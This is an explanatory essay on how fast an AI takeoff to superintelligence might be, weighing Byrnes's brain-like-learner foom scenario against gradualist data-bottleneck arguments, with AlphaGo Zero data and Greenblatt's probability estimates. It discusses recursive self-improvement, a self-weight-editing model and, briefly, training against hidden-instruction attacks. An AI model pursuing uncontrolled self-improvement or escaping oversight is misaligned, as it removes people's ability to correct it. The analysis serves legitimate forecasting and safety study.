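# Fast or slow AI takeoff: how data efficiency and continual learning bear on the speed of recursive self-improvement

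## Takeoff, sample efficiency and continual learning defined

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every domain. Nobody knows how long this would take, and estimates run from days to decades. Much of the disagreement now concerns how AI systems learn. Today's systems need far more data than a person does to become good at something. Once AI does AI research, this need for data might hold back all further progress, or the research might remove the need.

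In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for the loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term broadly to include cases in which people still do almost all the work and loops whose gains quickly fizzle out, so the term does not imply any particular speed. A software intelligence explosion is a narrower concept, in which AI progress accelerates through better software alone while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed.

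### Measuring a takeoff

The simplest measure of takeoff speed is the calendar time from human-level AI to superintelligence. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, reproduces these categories. Most people who argue about data today instead use "fast" to mean days to about two years and "slow" to mean many years.

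Measuring takeoff in calendar time requires a starting point, and "human-level" AI is a poor one because AI systems are much better than people at some things and much worse at others. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) measures from AI-human parity. A laboratory reaches parity when its AIs alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers would without any AI built after 2020. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, instead measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them.

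Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test based on economic output instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (He offered a parallel version with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.) At 3% growth a year, Christiano's figure for the world before takeoff, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. So even a "slow" takeoff includes four years of growth at roughly six times the pre-takeoff rate. The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins, so a takeoff would not count as slow if output were only two years into such a boom when it doubled within a year.

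Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of sudden takeoff, objected to this framing in an exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He was willing to predict that no four-year doubling would come first, but he argued that output is a poor measure of AI's abilities. He pointed out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that the remaining delay is bureaucratic, so AI could become very capable while world output stayed on trend almost to the end.

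A takeoff can be fast by the calendar and slow by Christiano's test. Suppose AI became superintelligent within a year of parity, but factories, permits and habits changed so slowly that world output then took four years to double, and only later doubled in a single year. For a question about how AI learns, calendar time is the more direct measure, because it tracks what AI can do. Christiano's test is also useful, because it tracks whether the world gets a period of large but survivable change before the largest change arrives.

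### The start and the length

People often confuse a takeoff's start date with its length. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* describes one such confusion, a long-held misreading of "slow takeoff" as a claim about calendar time. People were using the term to mean a smooth takeoff, one without a sudden jump. A smooth takeoff could well finish earlier than an abrupt one, because useful AI would be helping with the research sooner.

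Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same problem. Christiano wrote that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous, since people who expect slow takeoff usually expect the large impact to come later. Christiano was counting back from the arrival of superintelligence and Yudkowsky forward from the present, and each statement holds from its own starting point.

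The start date and the length of takeoff can vary independently. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, guesses that human-level AI of the kind he expects is probably 5 to 25 years away, but he expects the takeoff after it to be extremely short. Forethought likewise says that a shortage of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research but slow later progress much less. Evidence that a lack of data limits today's models therefore bears most directly on the start date. It bears on the length only if the same limit applies to the systems that exist during takeoff, which may learn differently.

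### How a language model learns now

A language model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Training adjusts these weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across very large amounts of text, and the training program changes the weights slightly to reduce each error.

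In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a checker scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes this in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) as a way of manufacturing data: the developer uses computing power to generate attempts until the checker has found some good ones, then trains the model to predict those. This works only if the model already has some chance of finding a correct solution, so, on Patel's account, developers also buy worked examples from human experts in one field after another. Even then, a single task can take hundreds or thousands of attempts, whereas a student might work through a textbook problem once or twice.

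In-context learning is when a model picks up a task from material in its current input, with no change to its weights. For example, a user can paste in the manual for an unfamiliar program, and the model can often start using it. This takes far less data than training but uses much more memory per token, because the model keeps a detailed working record of every token in its input. Patel gives figures for Meta's Llama 3 70B in a second essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). The working record grows by 320 kilobytes for each token of input, while the size of the weights divided by the number of training tokens is about 0.075 bits per token. The difference is a factor of about 35 million, which gives a sense of how heavily training compresses its data.

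As *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* puts it, everything a model learns in context vanishes when the conversation ends, much as a patient with anterograde amnesia forms no new memories. The model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so if users spend a month correcting the same mistake, the model will still make it the next month unless the developer trains a new version.

Fixed weights remain the norm, with minor exceptions. Inc. Russia reports that customers of Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, connect an openly available model to their own work applications and gather feedback on its output, and the platform then retrains the model automatically. In November 2026 a team from six American universities posted a preprint about a model that edited its own weights without any training. Its best edit raised accuracy on held-out maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according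 to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). But each session began again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

### Two separate properties

Sample efficiency, or data efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. People are the usual standard of comparison. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. By Patel's count, a frontier language model trains on close to a million times as many words as a person hears and reads while growing up.

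Sample efficiency depends on what one counts as data. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game if both had two hours with it, but it plays dozens of simulated games internally for each step in the real one. It is more efficient than the person if only real play counts, but may not be if simulated play counts too. For takeoff, real experience seems the right thing to count, because a data centre can produce simulated experience on its own but must get real experience from outside.

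Continual learning, also called online learning, means that a model makes lasting improvements from experience after release, without the developer retraining it separately. Patel's stricter definition requires that deployment update the model's weights. A model that kept every past conversation in its input would meet the first definition but not Patel's.

Either property can occur without the other.

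| | Keeps learning after release | Stays fixed after release |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from little data | A person, who learns to drive in about 20 hours and goes on improving at work for years | EfficientZero, which learns an Atari game from two hours of real play, after which training stops |
| Needs vast data | Cursor Tab, which learns from more than 400 million requests a day | A standard language model, whose weights developers freeze after training on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens |

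Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers in the code editor Cursor, learns from use. But it learns only which suggestions people accept, and it learns the same thing from everybody. According to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, no system companies have shipped so far learns different things for different users in this way. A single working session may give a person plenty to learn from but contain too little data for today's methods of updating weights.

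An employee's most useful knowledge is often about one organisation, such as how its parts fit together, whom to ask and what tends to go wrong. Very little data exists on any of this, so a system could learn it on the job only if it were sample-efficient and able to learn continually. In-context learning needs few examples but does not last, while Cursor Tab retains what it learns but needs many examples.

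The two properties would also affect takeoff differently: sample efficiency would reduce the data a system needs, and continual learning would let it keep learning as it is used. Many copies of a continual learner can also pool what each has learned, an advantage people lack. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a commentary on Patel's views, quotes him as saying that human-like continual learning might bring a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" even without further progress in algorithms.

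### Bostrom's relation and the three positions

Bostrom offered a compact way to sort arguments about speed. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes it as

dI/dt = O / R

where I is the system's intelligence, O is optimisation power, meaning the effort that goes into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, meaning how strongly the system resists improvement. Benthall points out that Bostrom gave no units for any of these, so the relation predicts nothing by itself. Its use is to make people say which term they expect to change.

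Bostrom expected optimisation power and recalcitrance both to change in ways that would speed up takeoff. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, gives his reasons. Optimisation power would rise as human-level AI attracted money and talent, and would rise faster after "crossover", the point at which the AI itself starts to contribute most of the improvement. Recalcitrance might fall abruptly if one last insight completed an otherwise finished algorithm. It might also be low for what Bostrom called content, because a capable AI could quickly read the whole internet. A commenter on the notes asked why an AI would not have read most of the internet already, on its way to becoming human-level. Language models have since supported this objection, since their pretraining begins with that text, and the content left for them to learn is mostly what nobody wrote down.

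Benthall reached the opposite conclusion to Bostrom. He took prediction as a core part of intelligence and listed what could improve it: more accurate calculation, faster calculation, better prior assumptions, and better data. Accuracy and speed have ceilings. He argued that a system cannot intelligently revise its own priors, since a prior is by definition whatever the system did not learn from data. The remaining way to improve is through better data, which the system has to collect from its surroundings. The argument about priors looks weak when one AI designs another, because a researcher, human or machine, can compare learning algorithms and build the successor around the one that learned best. This amounts to giving the successor a better prior.

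The field is now split between three positions. Byrnes expects someone to discover a brain-like learning algorithm that needs little data or computing power, and a sudden takeoff to follow. The gradualist position, which much of the material in Patel's essays supports, is that AI will keep depending on data that only real work can supply, so takeoff will take many years. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* names Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, among the optimists about sample efficiency. He expects automated research to find an efficient learner first and AI to learn the economy's many jobs afterwards.

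In Bostrom's terms, Byrnes forecasts that recalcitrance will collapse so far that takeoff would be sharp even without recursive self-improvement to raise optimisation power. Gradualists can grant that optimisation power will rise as AI joins the research, but they expect recalcitrance to stay high because more thinking does not by itself supply the missing data. In Davidson's account, optimisation power rises first, inside the laboratory, and much of the new effort then goes into reducing the part of recalcitrance that comes from the need for data.

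## The case for a sudden takeoff from a brain-like learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes studies the brain to prepare for AI that learns as the brain does. In his June 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that such AI could go from obscurity to superintelligence in two years or less ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff). Most other people who expect a fast takeoff think language models will cause it by automating AI research. Byrnes thinks language models will never become superintelligent, however much developers improve them. He states this belief without arguing for it, so the essay only describes what would follow if someone discovered a very different learning algorithm.

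### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes starts from the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and learns from experience. Evolution shaped this design on the African savannah, and people have since used it, unmodified, to invent farming, science, computers and rockets. So at least one algorithm exists that can do all this, but nobody knows how it works. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the six layers do, and have built only toy simulations from them. Byrnes reasons that if one of the theories were correct and complete, programmers could turn it into software that does what the cortex does.

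He also thinks the algorithm must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in a small genome and because little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. One commenter on the essay estimated that about a megabyte of DNA codes for the brain. Another warned that the genome is probably compressed, so a megabyte of it could hold many more ideas than a megabyte of ordinary code. Byrnes agrees that nobody will find the algorithm by reading DNA, and he puts more weight on the uniformity of the cortex. He says language models are missing a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

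The brain is good evidence that such an algorithm is possible, but much weaker evidence about how hard it is to find or whether it would be discovered all at once.

### One learner for every job

Suppose a company wants AI to do a new kind of work, such as industrial design. Economists typically expect people to do research and development for each such application. Those who expect language models to become generally intelligent think AI will do it instead. Byrnes thinks it won't be necessary. About eight billion people share one basic brain design, and any of them who wants to take up industrial design can work out how. Similarly, a person controlling an unfamiliar robot gets much better within a few hours, without an engineer first redesigning their brain.

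In the comments, Byrnes applies this to running a restaurant. A developer of language models might collect emails and files from many successful restaurant owners, or build a simulated restaurant for reinforcement learning. Human owners have not needed to do either. Collecting the data can be slow and expensive, and sometimes the data does not exist. Byrnes accepts that the difference would hardly matter if AI could always do this preparation quickly and cheaply, but he doubts that it could.

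This part of his view bears most directly on data. If AI could learn a job the way a new restaurant owner does, a shortage of records about the job would be a much smaller obstacle. The AI would still have to run the restaurant for a while, and customers would arrive no faster than they do for a human owner.

The superintelligence Byrnes imagines could learn a new subject quickly, so it need not start out knowing everything. It might have no answer when first asked about cryptocurrency. After a day of reading and experimenting, which at its speed would amount to months or years of study, it would know more than the world's experts.

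### Why most of the work would come before the learner looked useful

Byrnes expects a powerful new algorithm to improve quickly once people notice it. His main reason concerns imitation learning, which means training a system to reproduce what people wrote or did. Pretraining, a form of imitation learning, gave language models a great deal of human ability early. But Byrnes sees a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge, beyond which it is unclear how to make the models much better. A commenter asked whether reinforcement learning was already taking models past that ceiling. Byrnes replied that his argument would also work with the weaker claim that imitation supplied almost all of their power up to 2024.

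He thinks people do not learn this way. Someone who hears a remark she doesn't understand will say "huh?" rather than start repeating it. Children who grow up without any grammatical language will invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but a language model trained without any grammatical text would not invent a grammar.

A learner that does not imitate gets no head start, so for much of its development it would do worse than language models and attract little money or attention. To look clearly relevant, it would have to use language and do intellectual work that language models cannot do. Byrnes says that a learner that got that far would already have overcome every obstacle to superintelligence he can imagine. The remaining gains would come easily, from more neurons, more speed, stronger curiosity, and many copies that share what they learn.

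The argument depends heavily on the capability level at which Byrnes starts measuring the takeoff. He counts the new learner as relevant only once it beats language models, so each improvement in language models raises that level and narrows the remaining gap to superintelligence. Progress below that level could still be long and slow. Byrnes agrees that a lot of the work happens there, but he expects almost nobody to be watching it.

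### Byrnes's guesses

Byrnes attaches numbers to this picture and presents them as guesses.

| Quantity | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Hardware to train and run a human-level system | About one consumer gaming GPU (graphics chip) |
| Length of a training run, from random start to adult level | A couple of weeks |
| Further research between "seemingly irrelevant" and superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
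| Calendar time for the same gap | 0 to 2 years |

The hardware guess comes from his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and he defends it elsewhere. He also says that such a system could train with a thousandth of the computation that language models used in 2022. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10²². A commenter roughly estimated the computation in a human lifetime at 3 × 10²³ operations, about 15 times more, and put its price at roughly $200,000 in 2025. A small company could afford even this larger amount.

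Byrnes assumes the two-week training run would use about ten data-centre chips. He says training might take many months on a single gaming GPU. He also assumes the system would develop at least 100 times faster than a person. At 100 times, the equivalent of 20 years of human development would take about ten weeks, so finishing in two weeks would require either a factor of about 500 or fewer years' worth of development. He expects researchers to find most of the speed improvements early, since nobody wants to wait a year for a result when a few months of engineering would make the run much shorter.

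The research estimate is the most unusual of the four. Byrnes reads *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents take over AI research, as requiring millions of person-years to cross the same gap, more than 30,000 times his own upper guess. Yet the takeoff in *AI 2027* is also short, because AI does most of the research. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a laboratory that had just automated its research could run the equivalent of a million human researchers. It would do a million person-years of research in one year.

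Byrnes does not rule out a single training run that takes an AI from irrelevance to superintelligence within a week. A developer with a large lead and excellent secrecy could choose to go slowly, but he expects this to add months at best. His estimate of 0 to 2 years also starts before human-level ability, unlike most measures of takeoff, so the step from human level to superintelligence would take less time than that.

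### A sharp takeoff without self-improvement

Byrnes and *AI 2027* both describe a short takeoff, but for different reasons. As Byrnes reads the scenario, AI becomes steeply harder to improve, but the effort put into improving it rises even more steeply. Byrnes himself expects recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for how hard a system is to improve, to be low from the moment the new kind of AI does anything impressive, so ordinary effort would be enough. By his upper guess, 30 researchers could cross the gap in a year without help from AI.

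Byrnes does think AI would probably join the research at some point, but this would cut only a little off the end of an already short period. He differs here from Yudkowsky, who has historically put great emphasis on AI that is good at AI research. Byrnes expects AI to become good at research through a general competence that carries over to every other field, so the change people are arguing about would already have happened by the time AI could redesign itself.

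Evidence against a self-improvement loop therefore only slightly weakens Byrnes's case. A critic has to show that the new algorithm would be hard to find, or that it would be slow to improve once people found it.

### The challenge to name a bottleneck

Christiano's style of argument suggests one reason for slow improvement. Before AI reaches human level, developers can compensate for its weaknesses by adding scale, speed and copies. They would then have used up many of the easy gains by the time it reached human level.

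Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if something slowed it down. If one ingredient is easy, a gradualist can say that another must be the bottleneck, but cannot say this about every ingredient. The bottleneck would have to allow the new AI to do impressive things that are clearly on the way to general intelligence, yet keep it from becoming superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. Byrnes cannot think of anything that fits. Neuroscientists have also written roughly 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, and he says that once researchers understood the broad outline, they could look up the remaining tricks whenever they got stuck.

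A gradualist could answer that language models have improved through a long series of algorithmic advances, and that a new kind of AI would need its own series. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes says he thinks this story is somewhat misleading even for language models. To the extent that it is true, he attributes it to their reliance on data and computing power, which he thinks brain-like AI would not share.

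His critics have named some candidates. Greenblatt, in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, proposes computing efficiency. The first version of the new AI might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts, while already being better than people at some specific tasks. Matching the brain's efficiency would take a while, and in the meantime progress would depend on how fast companies could add chips. Another commenter suggests the number of separate insights. If the brain combines, say, 20 innovations, a developer who had found only a few might have AI that was extremely expensive or about as capable as an unskilled worker, and finding the rest would be slow.

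Both candidates, if real, would meet Byrnes's conditions. He responds to the idea of missing insights by arguing that AI without them could do nothing language models can't, so it would still be below the level at which his takeoff starts. That is possible, but he gives no independent reason to think all the essential parts become necessary at the same point. An algorithm with only some of them might beat language models at some valuable work, such as learning on the job, and remain poor at the rest. The gradualists' own candidate is real-world experience.

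### What the Go programs show

Byrnes compares his learner to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. AlphaZero had to learn from scratch to reach human level, but he says it then needed very little extra work to become far better than people. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that the program reached superhuman play within 24 hours, given only the rules.

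The record is more detailed for its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how it learned. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search procedure used the network to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations per move, and usually found better moves than the network alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

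Greenblatt estimated the program's strength by eye from the published training curve. His estimates appear below alongside what Silver and colleagues state directly. A 200-point lead in Elo rating corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

| Hours of training | Strength of AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|
| 0 | Plays random moves |
| 3 | Chases captures, much like a human beginner |
| 15 | About 2,400 Elo, roughly the 1,000th-best human (Greenblatt's reading) |
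| 19 | Shows the fundamentals of life and death, influence and territory |
| Within 24 | Beats a similar network that learned from human games |
| 36 | Outperforms AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 |
| 40 | About 4,000 Elo, somewhat above the best human (Greenblatt's reading) |
| 72 | Beats AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 |

AlphaGo Zero was below beginner level for about 3 hours, between beginner and the best human for another 33 to 37 hours, or roughly half of the three-day run, and above the best human for the rest. Silver and colleagues describe its learning as smooth, and the curve doesn't show a long period of hidden progress followed by a sudden jump. The run does support Byrnes's claim about research effort, because the system went from random to superhuman play without human intervention.

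The team extended the lead with more computation and little new design. They trained a second version, with a network twice as deep, for about 40 days, more than 13 times as long as the first run. It finished at 5,185 Elo, over 1,400 points above AlphaGo Lee.

The history of Go programs as a whole looks more gradual. DeepMind (2017) puts Crazy Stone, an earlier program, at about 1,900 Elo. AlphaGo Fan, at about 3,100, beat the European champion in October 2015. AlphaGo Lee followed five months later, and in January 2017 AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 online. All three AlphaGo versions drew on human games. People saw Go programs pass through the human range before AlphaGo Zero appeared, and Greenblatt points out that this took many years in both chess and Go. The last stretch was still quick, with DeepMind going from beating the European champion to beating top professionals in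 15 months.

#### How much computation the human range takes

Greenblatt also tried to express the width of the human range in computation. He places a skilled Go player about 2 standard deviations above the median player, and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5 above it. If each tenfold increase in computation adds *s* standard deviations of skill, closing the gap of 5.5 standard deviations takes 10^(5.5/*s*) times as much computation.

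The AlphaGo Zero curve suggests that *s* is close to 4, which gives a factor of about 24. Greenblatt's range for Go is 30 to 300, because a single training run can make progress look misleadingly fast. For AI in general, around the point where it matches top humans, he expects *s* to be about 1.2, which gives a factor of about 38,000. His estimate of *s* rests partly on how much better GPT-4 did than GPT-3.5 on human exams. The correlation between brain size and IQ suggests that *s* could be as high as 6, which would give a factor of only 8, but this extrapolates from differences of about 12% in brain volume to a brain ten times as large.

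So takeoff would be much sharper if a brain-like learner gained skill as steeply as the brain-size figures suggest. Byrnes's low starting point also matters, because if human-level AI took 2 × 10²² operations to train, multiplying by 38,000 would give a training run about 40 times the size of GPT-4's. The biggest laboratories could probably manage a run that large without waiting years for new chip factories.

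#### What a game leaves out

Go is an easy setting for testing a learning algorithm. A World Economic Forum article (2017) describes it as a tightly constrained game of perfect information, and notes that AlphaGo Zero's training relied on accurate simulation of millions of games. The program had the rules from the start, every game ended in a clear win or loss, and losing did no harm. None of these conditions holds when developing a new drug or business plan.

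AlphaGo Zero was also far from sample-efficient. It played 4.9 million games against itself in its first run, which would take a person about 560 years at one game an hour without sleep. It learned quickly in calendar time because computers could generate the games quickly. Byrnes's learner would have to do well where experience is scarce. The evidence that this is possible comes from people, and Go provides almost none.

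Some commenters doubted even that comparison. One pointed out that a human brain needs 5 to 15 years of careful training by adults, and that no child who grew up without human contact has become a brilliant thinker. Byrnes replied that smart, eager people teach themselves a great deal from a library or the internet. He guesses that a young AI could get enough experience from some existing simulated environments, where it could practise things like stacking blocks, and from free access to the internet, especially YouTube. If he is right, most of the training material for his AI already exists. The guess is untested, and it is more plausible for general ability than for knowledge that nobody has written down or filmed.

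### Would someone have found it already?

One objection, which Byrnes associates with Christiano, is that if a much better algorithm existed, the enormous rewards for finding it should have led someone to it by now. Byrnes concedes that potentially very profitable technologies rather rarely make sudden leaps that could have happened many years earlier. He offers some exceptions: wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

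Most of these comparisons are weak. Few people were trying to improve suitcases or baseball bats, whereas companies have spent billions of dollars on AI. Nuclear chain reactions are a closer match because they first required advances in physics, and Byrnes suggests that AI may also need some missing piece of understanding. He also mentions the Riemann Hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that was still unproven when he wrote despite a long-standing $1 million prize, and the decades of confusion about cause and effect in statistics before Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. These cases show that an important idea can stay hidden while capable people look for it. They don't show how often this happens, so the rarity of sudden leaps is still evidence against his view.

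His strongest reply is that the cortex itself proves important ideas about learning remain undiscovered. One commenter disputed this by quoting Beren Millidge, whom the commenter described as knowing much more neuroscience, as writing that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter also noted that several alternatives to the transformer, the standard design for language models, match its performance but do not substantially exceed it. This could mean that scale matters more than design or, as someone else replied, that these designs all share the limits of one overall approach.

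A commenter who had modelled other parts of the brain thought the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, though perhaps more efficiently. Language models would then mainly lack counterparts to the structures beneath the cortex, and general AI would look like a language model with some additions. Byrnes thinks developers already know about those components and use them where they help. If he is wrong, developers could add the missing parts to existing systems as upgrades, and takeoff would be smoother.

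### Weaker versions and imitation

Greenblatt mainly objects that weaker versions of the new kind of AI would come first. Developers would run these early versions on huge numbers of chips to make up for their inefficiency, and would combine them with language models. He expects that someone with a large cluster would have automated big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

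Imitation could make the rise smoother still. Greenblatt argues that developers can add it to nearly any kind of AI, and that they would do so because it brings useful results sooner. Byrnes disagrees. He thinks a learner that included imitation would probably be no better than a language model. He imagines a brain module that made someone repeat by reflex whatever she heard people say, and thinks it would interfere with her understanding. Greenblatt answers that people do learn from imitation, and that developers only need to find some use for human data, even if the brain's own algorithm doesn't use it.

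The Go results give some support to both Greenblatt's case for a smoother start and Byrnes's case for a sharp finish, because human data gave an early advantage that did not last. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict expert moves. It played better at first, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day. The final version of AlphaGo Zero also won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used a similar algorithm together with human data.

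Byrnes suggests that language models are like the earlier Go programs and his new kind of AI is like AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt thinks this comparison weakens Byrnes's case, because it would mean that language models first automated a large share of human work, and that the new AI then overtook the best people over a year or two with vast computing resources. That takeoff would be fast, but very different from a small group with a few chips surprising an unprepared world.

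### From a simple idea to a working system

Simple ideas can also take years to get working. Greenblatt says that a 30-page guide could convey much of what makes modern language models work, yet developing those models took many years of research. He also thinks the brain is considerably more complicated than a language model. Byrnes also expects years of difficult work, but he thinks they will come before the new AI looks impressive.

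Another commenter made a related argument that evolution proceeds by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many parts that help individually. Copying some of them should then give partial results. Someone else replied with the example of a steam engine. Inventors developed it gradually from cruder machines that worked, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Whether researchers get partial results depends on the order in which they copy the parts, and on whether they copy the brain or build up from simpler learners that already work.

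The last doubt is whether brain-like learning would run efficiently on existing hardware. A commenter who had long worked in a laboratory that built detailed models of the cortex did not expect cortical learning to be vastly more efficient than language models. The commenter's reason was that language models suit the chips that run them, while the brain's methods suit living tissue, where each part works mainly with what is nearby. Byrnes answers that researchers are already working on running such algorithms efficiently on ordinary chips while the algorithms are still toys, so much of that engineering would be done before the AI did anything impressive. This seems reasonable, but making a toy run well does not guarantee that the full system will fit on one gaming GPU.

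In the comments, Greenblatt put the probability of a strict version of the scenario at roughly 3%. In that version, a small team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 high-end chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group builds powerful AI. He thought sudden jumps in general were more likely. He gave an advance worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress about a 10% chance of happening before AI research is fully automated, and about a 20% chance of happening at any point before AI far exceeds human ability. He also counted the massive investment in AI as modest evidence against Byrnes's view, by a factor of about two, because people who expected a more gradual takeoff had predicted that investment.

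Greenblatt and Byrnes are closer on calendar time than these figures suggest. Greenblatt expects takeoff to last between six months and a few years, with some chance of a decade, and the lower part of that range overlaps with Byrnes's 0 to 2 years. They disagree much more about whether powerful AI of the same kind would be widely used before superintelligence arrived.

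## The case for a gradual takeoff bound by real-world data

Byrnes challenges gradualists to name a bottleneck, and they name experience of real work. They argue that AI gets good at what it practises, that most of the material it would need to practise the world's jobs does not exist yet, and that only AI working in those jobs will produce it. If so, AIs doing research in a data centre could think a thousand times faster than people and still have to wait for other AIs to produce that material on the job. Much of the evidence for this view comes from how developers teach language models new skills today.

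### How developers add a skill

Suppose a developer wants its model to build financial spreadsheets. It pays finance professionals to complete example tasks and explain their reasoning, then trains the model to imitate them. The professionals also write rubrics, lists of criteria for scoring work that has no single right answer. Engineers build a practice environment, such as a simulated office computer with a set of tasks and an automatic scorer. The model then practises there by reinforcement learning, attempting each task hundreds or thousands of times.

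According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, at least hundreds of experts contribute data for each skill. Mercor and Surge, which recruit such experts, have advertised for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic merger paperwork. The industry that supplies this data earns billions of dollars a year.

The practice environments are just as specific. *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), by Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, cites Mechanize, a company that makes them. Mechanize says one engineer spends a week on each environment to fix one failure noticed in a leading model. At that rate, a thousand engineers would fix about 50,000 failures a year.

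AI systems might do this work much faster than human engineers, so the amount of work is not a bottleneck in itself. Gradualists also need to show that AI could not do it without help from outside the laboratory. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading developers, told *Transformer* that human expertise is the main constraint. His company trains models to resist attacks that hide instructions in the text a model reads, and only a limited number of people are very good at designing such attacks. He said that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop". But some practice material no longer needs experts. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) used only openly available language models to generate 15,096 tasks in the use of software tools.

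### Patel's inference from what developers do

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that developers would not be building skills into their models beforehand if the models were soon going to learn on the job as people do. People do not rehearse every piece of software they might ever need before they start work, and models that learned the same way would not need to either. If models will not soon learn this way, he argues, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not close. By AGI he means AI that could completely automate, say, 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

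Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist told him that her work had recently involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there said this was a textbook problem that developers could easily train a model to solve. Patel agrees, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist will have a different small problem next week. A separate training project for each problem would cost more than it saved. Employers value people partly because a colleague can explain such a task to them in a few sentences.

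His second example is robotics. People quickly learn to control a robot, so existing hardware can already do useful work under intelligent control. Yet robotics companies collect recordings from a thousand homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

People who expect a fast takeoff reply that developers need these clumsy methods only to train an AI researcher, and that millions of copies of it can then work out how to learn efficiently. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He doubts that developers themselves believe in this plan, because they are also training models in skills an AI researcher doesn't need, such as a consultant's skill with PowerPoint.

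The inference is good evidence about current models, but weaker evidence about how soon they will improve. A company that expected efficient learners in three years would still want revenue until then. It might also build in common skills because one round of training can serve every customer. Patel accepts this for web browsers and other common tools, and *The data black hole at the center of AI* goes further, arguing that a developer can be extremely wasteful in training and still make money because it spreads the cost over billions of sessions. So developers would have reason to build in many skills whatever they believed about the future of learning. Practice in enough different environments might even be how a model learns to learn, in which case the work Patel regards as a detour would help produce efficient learners.

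*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* also disputes how much current models fail to learn. Patel had described writing an essay with a language model. Its suggestions became good only after he had rewritten several paragraphs himself, and it lost what it had picked up about his style when the session ended. The commentary attributes much of this problem to how little work has gone into the surrounding tools so far. This is plausible for a writer's style, because a written guide and some examples could carry much of it from one session to the next. It is less plausible for the macrophages, where part of the skill is visual and hard to put into words.

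### Agents that report to a central model

Patel thinks most discussions of takeoff neglect what will drive progress after AGI. People mostly get better at things through experience in the relevant field, and he expects the same of AI. He borrows a picture from Beren Millidge in which AI agents learn by doing jobs, and a central model is periodically trained to reproduce what they can do, a process called distillation. The agents could be quite specialised, each combining a shared core of reasoning ability with the knowledge its job requires.

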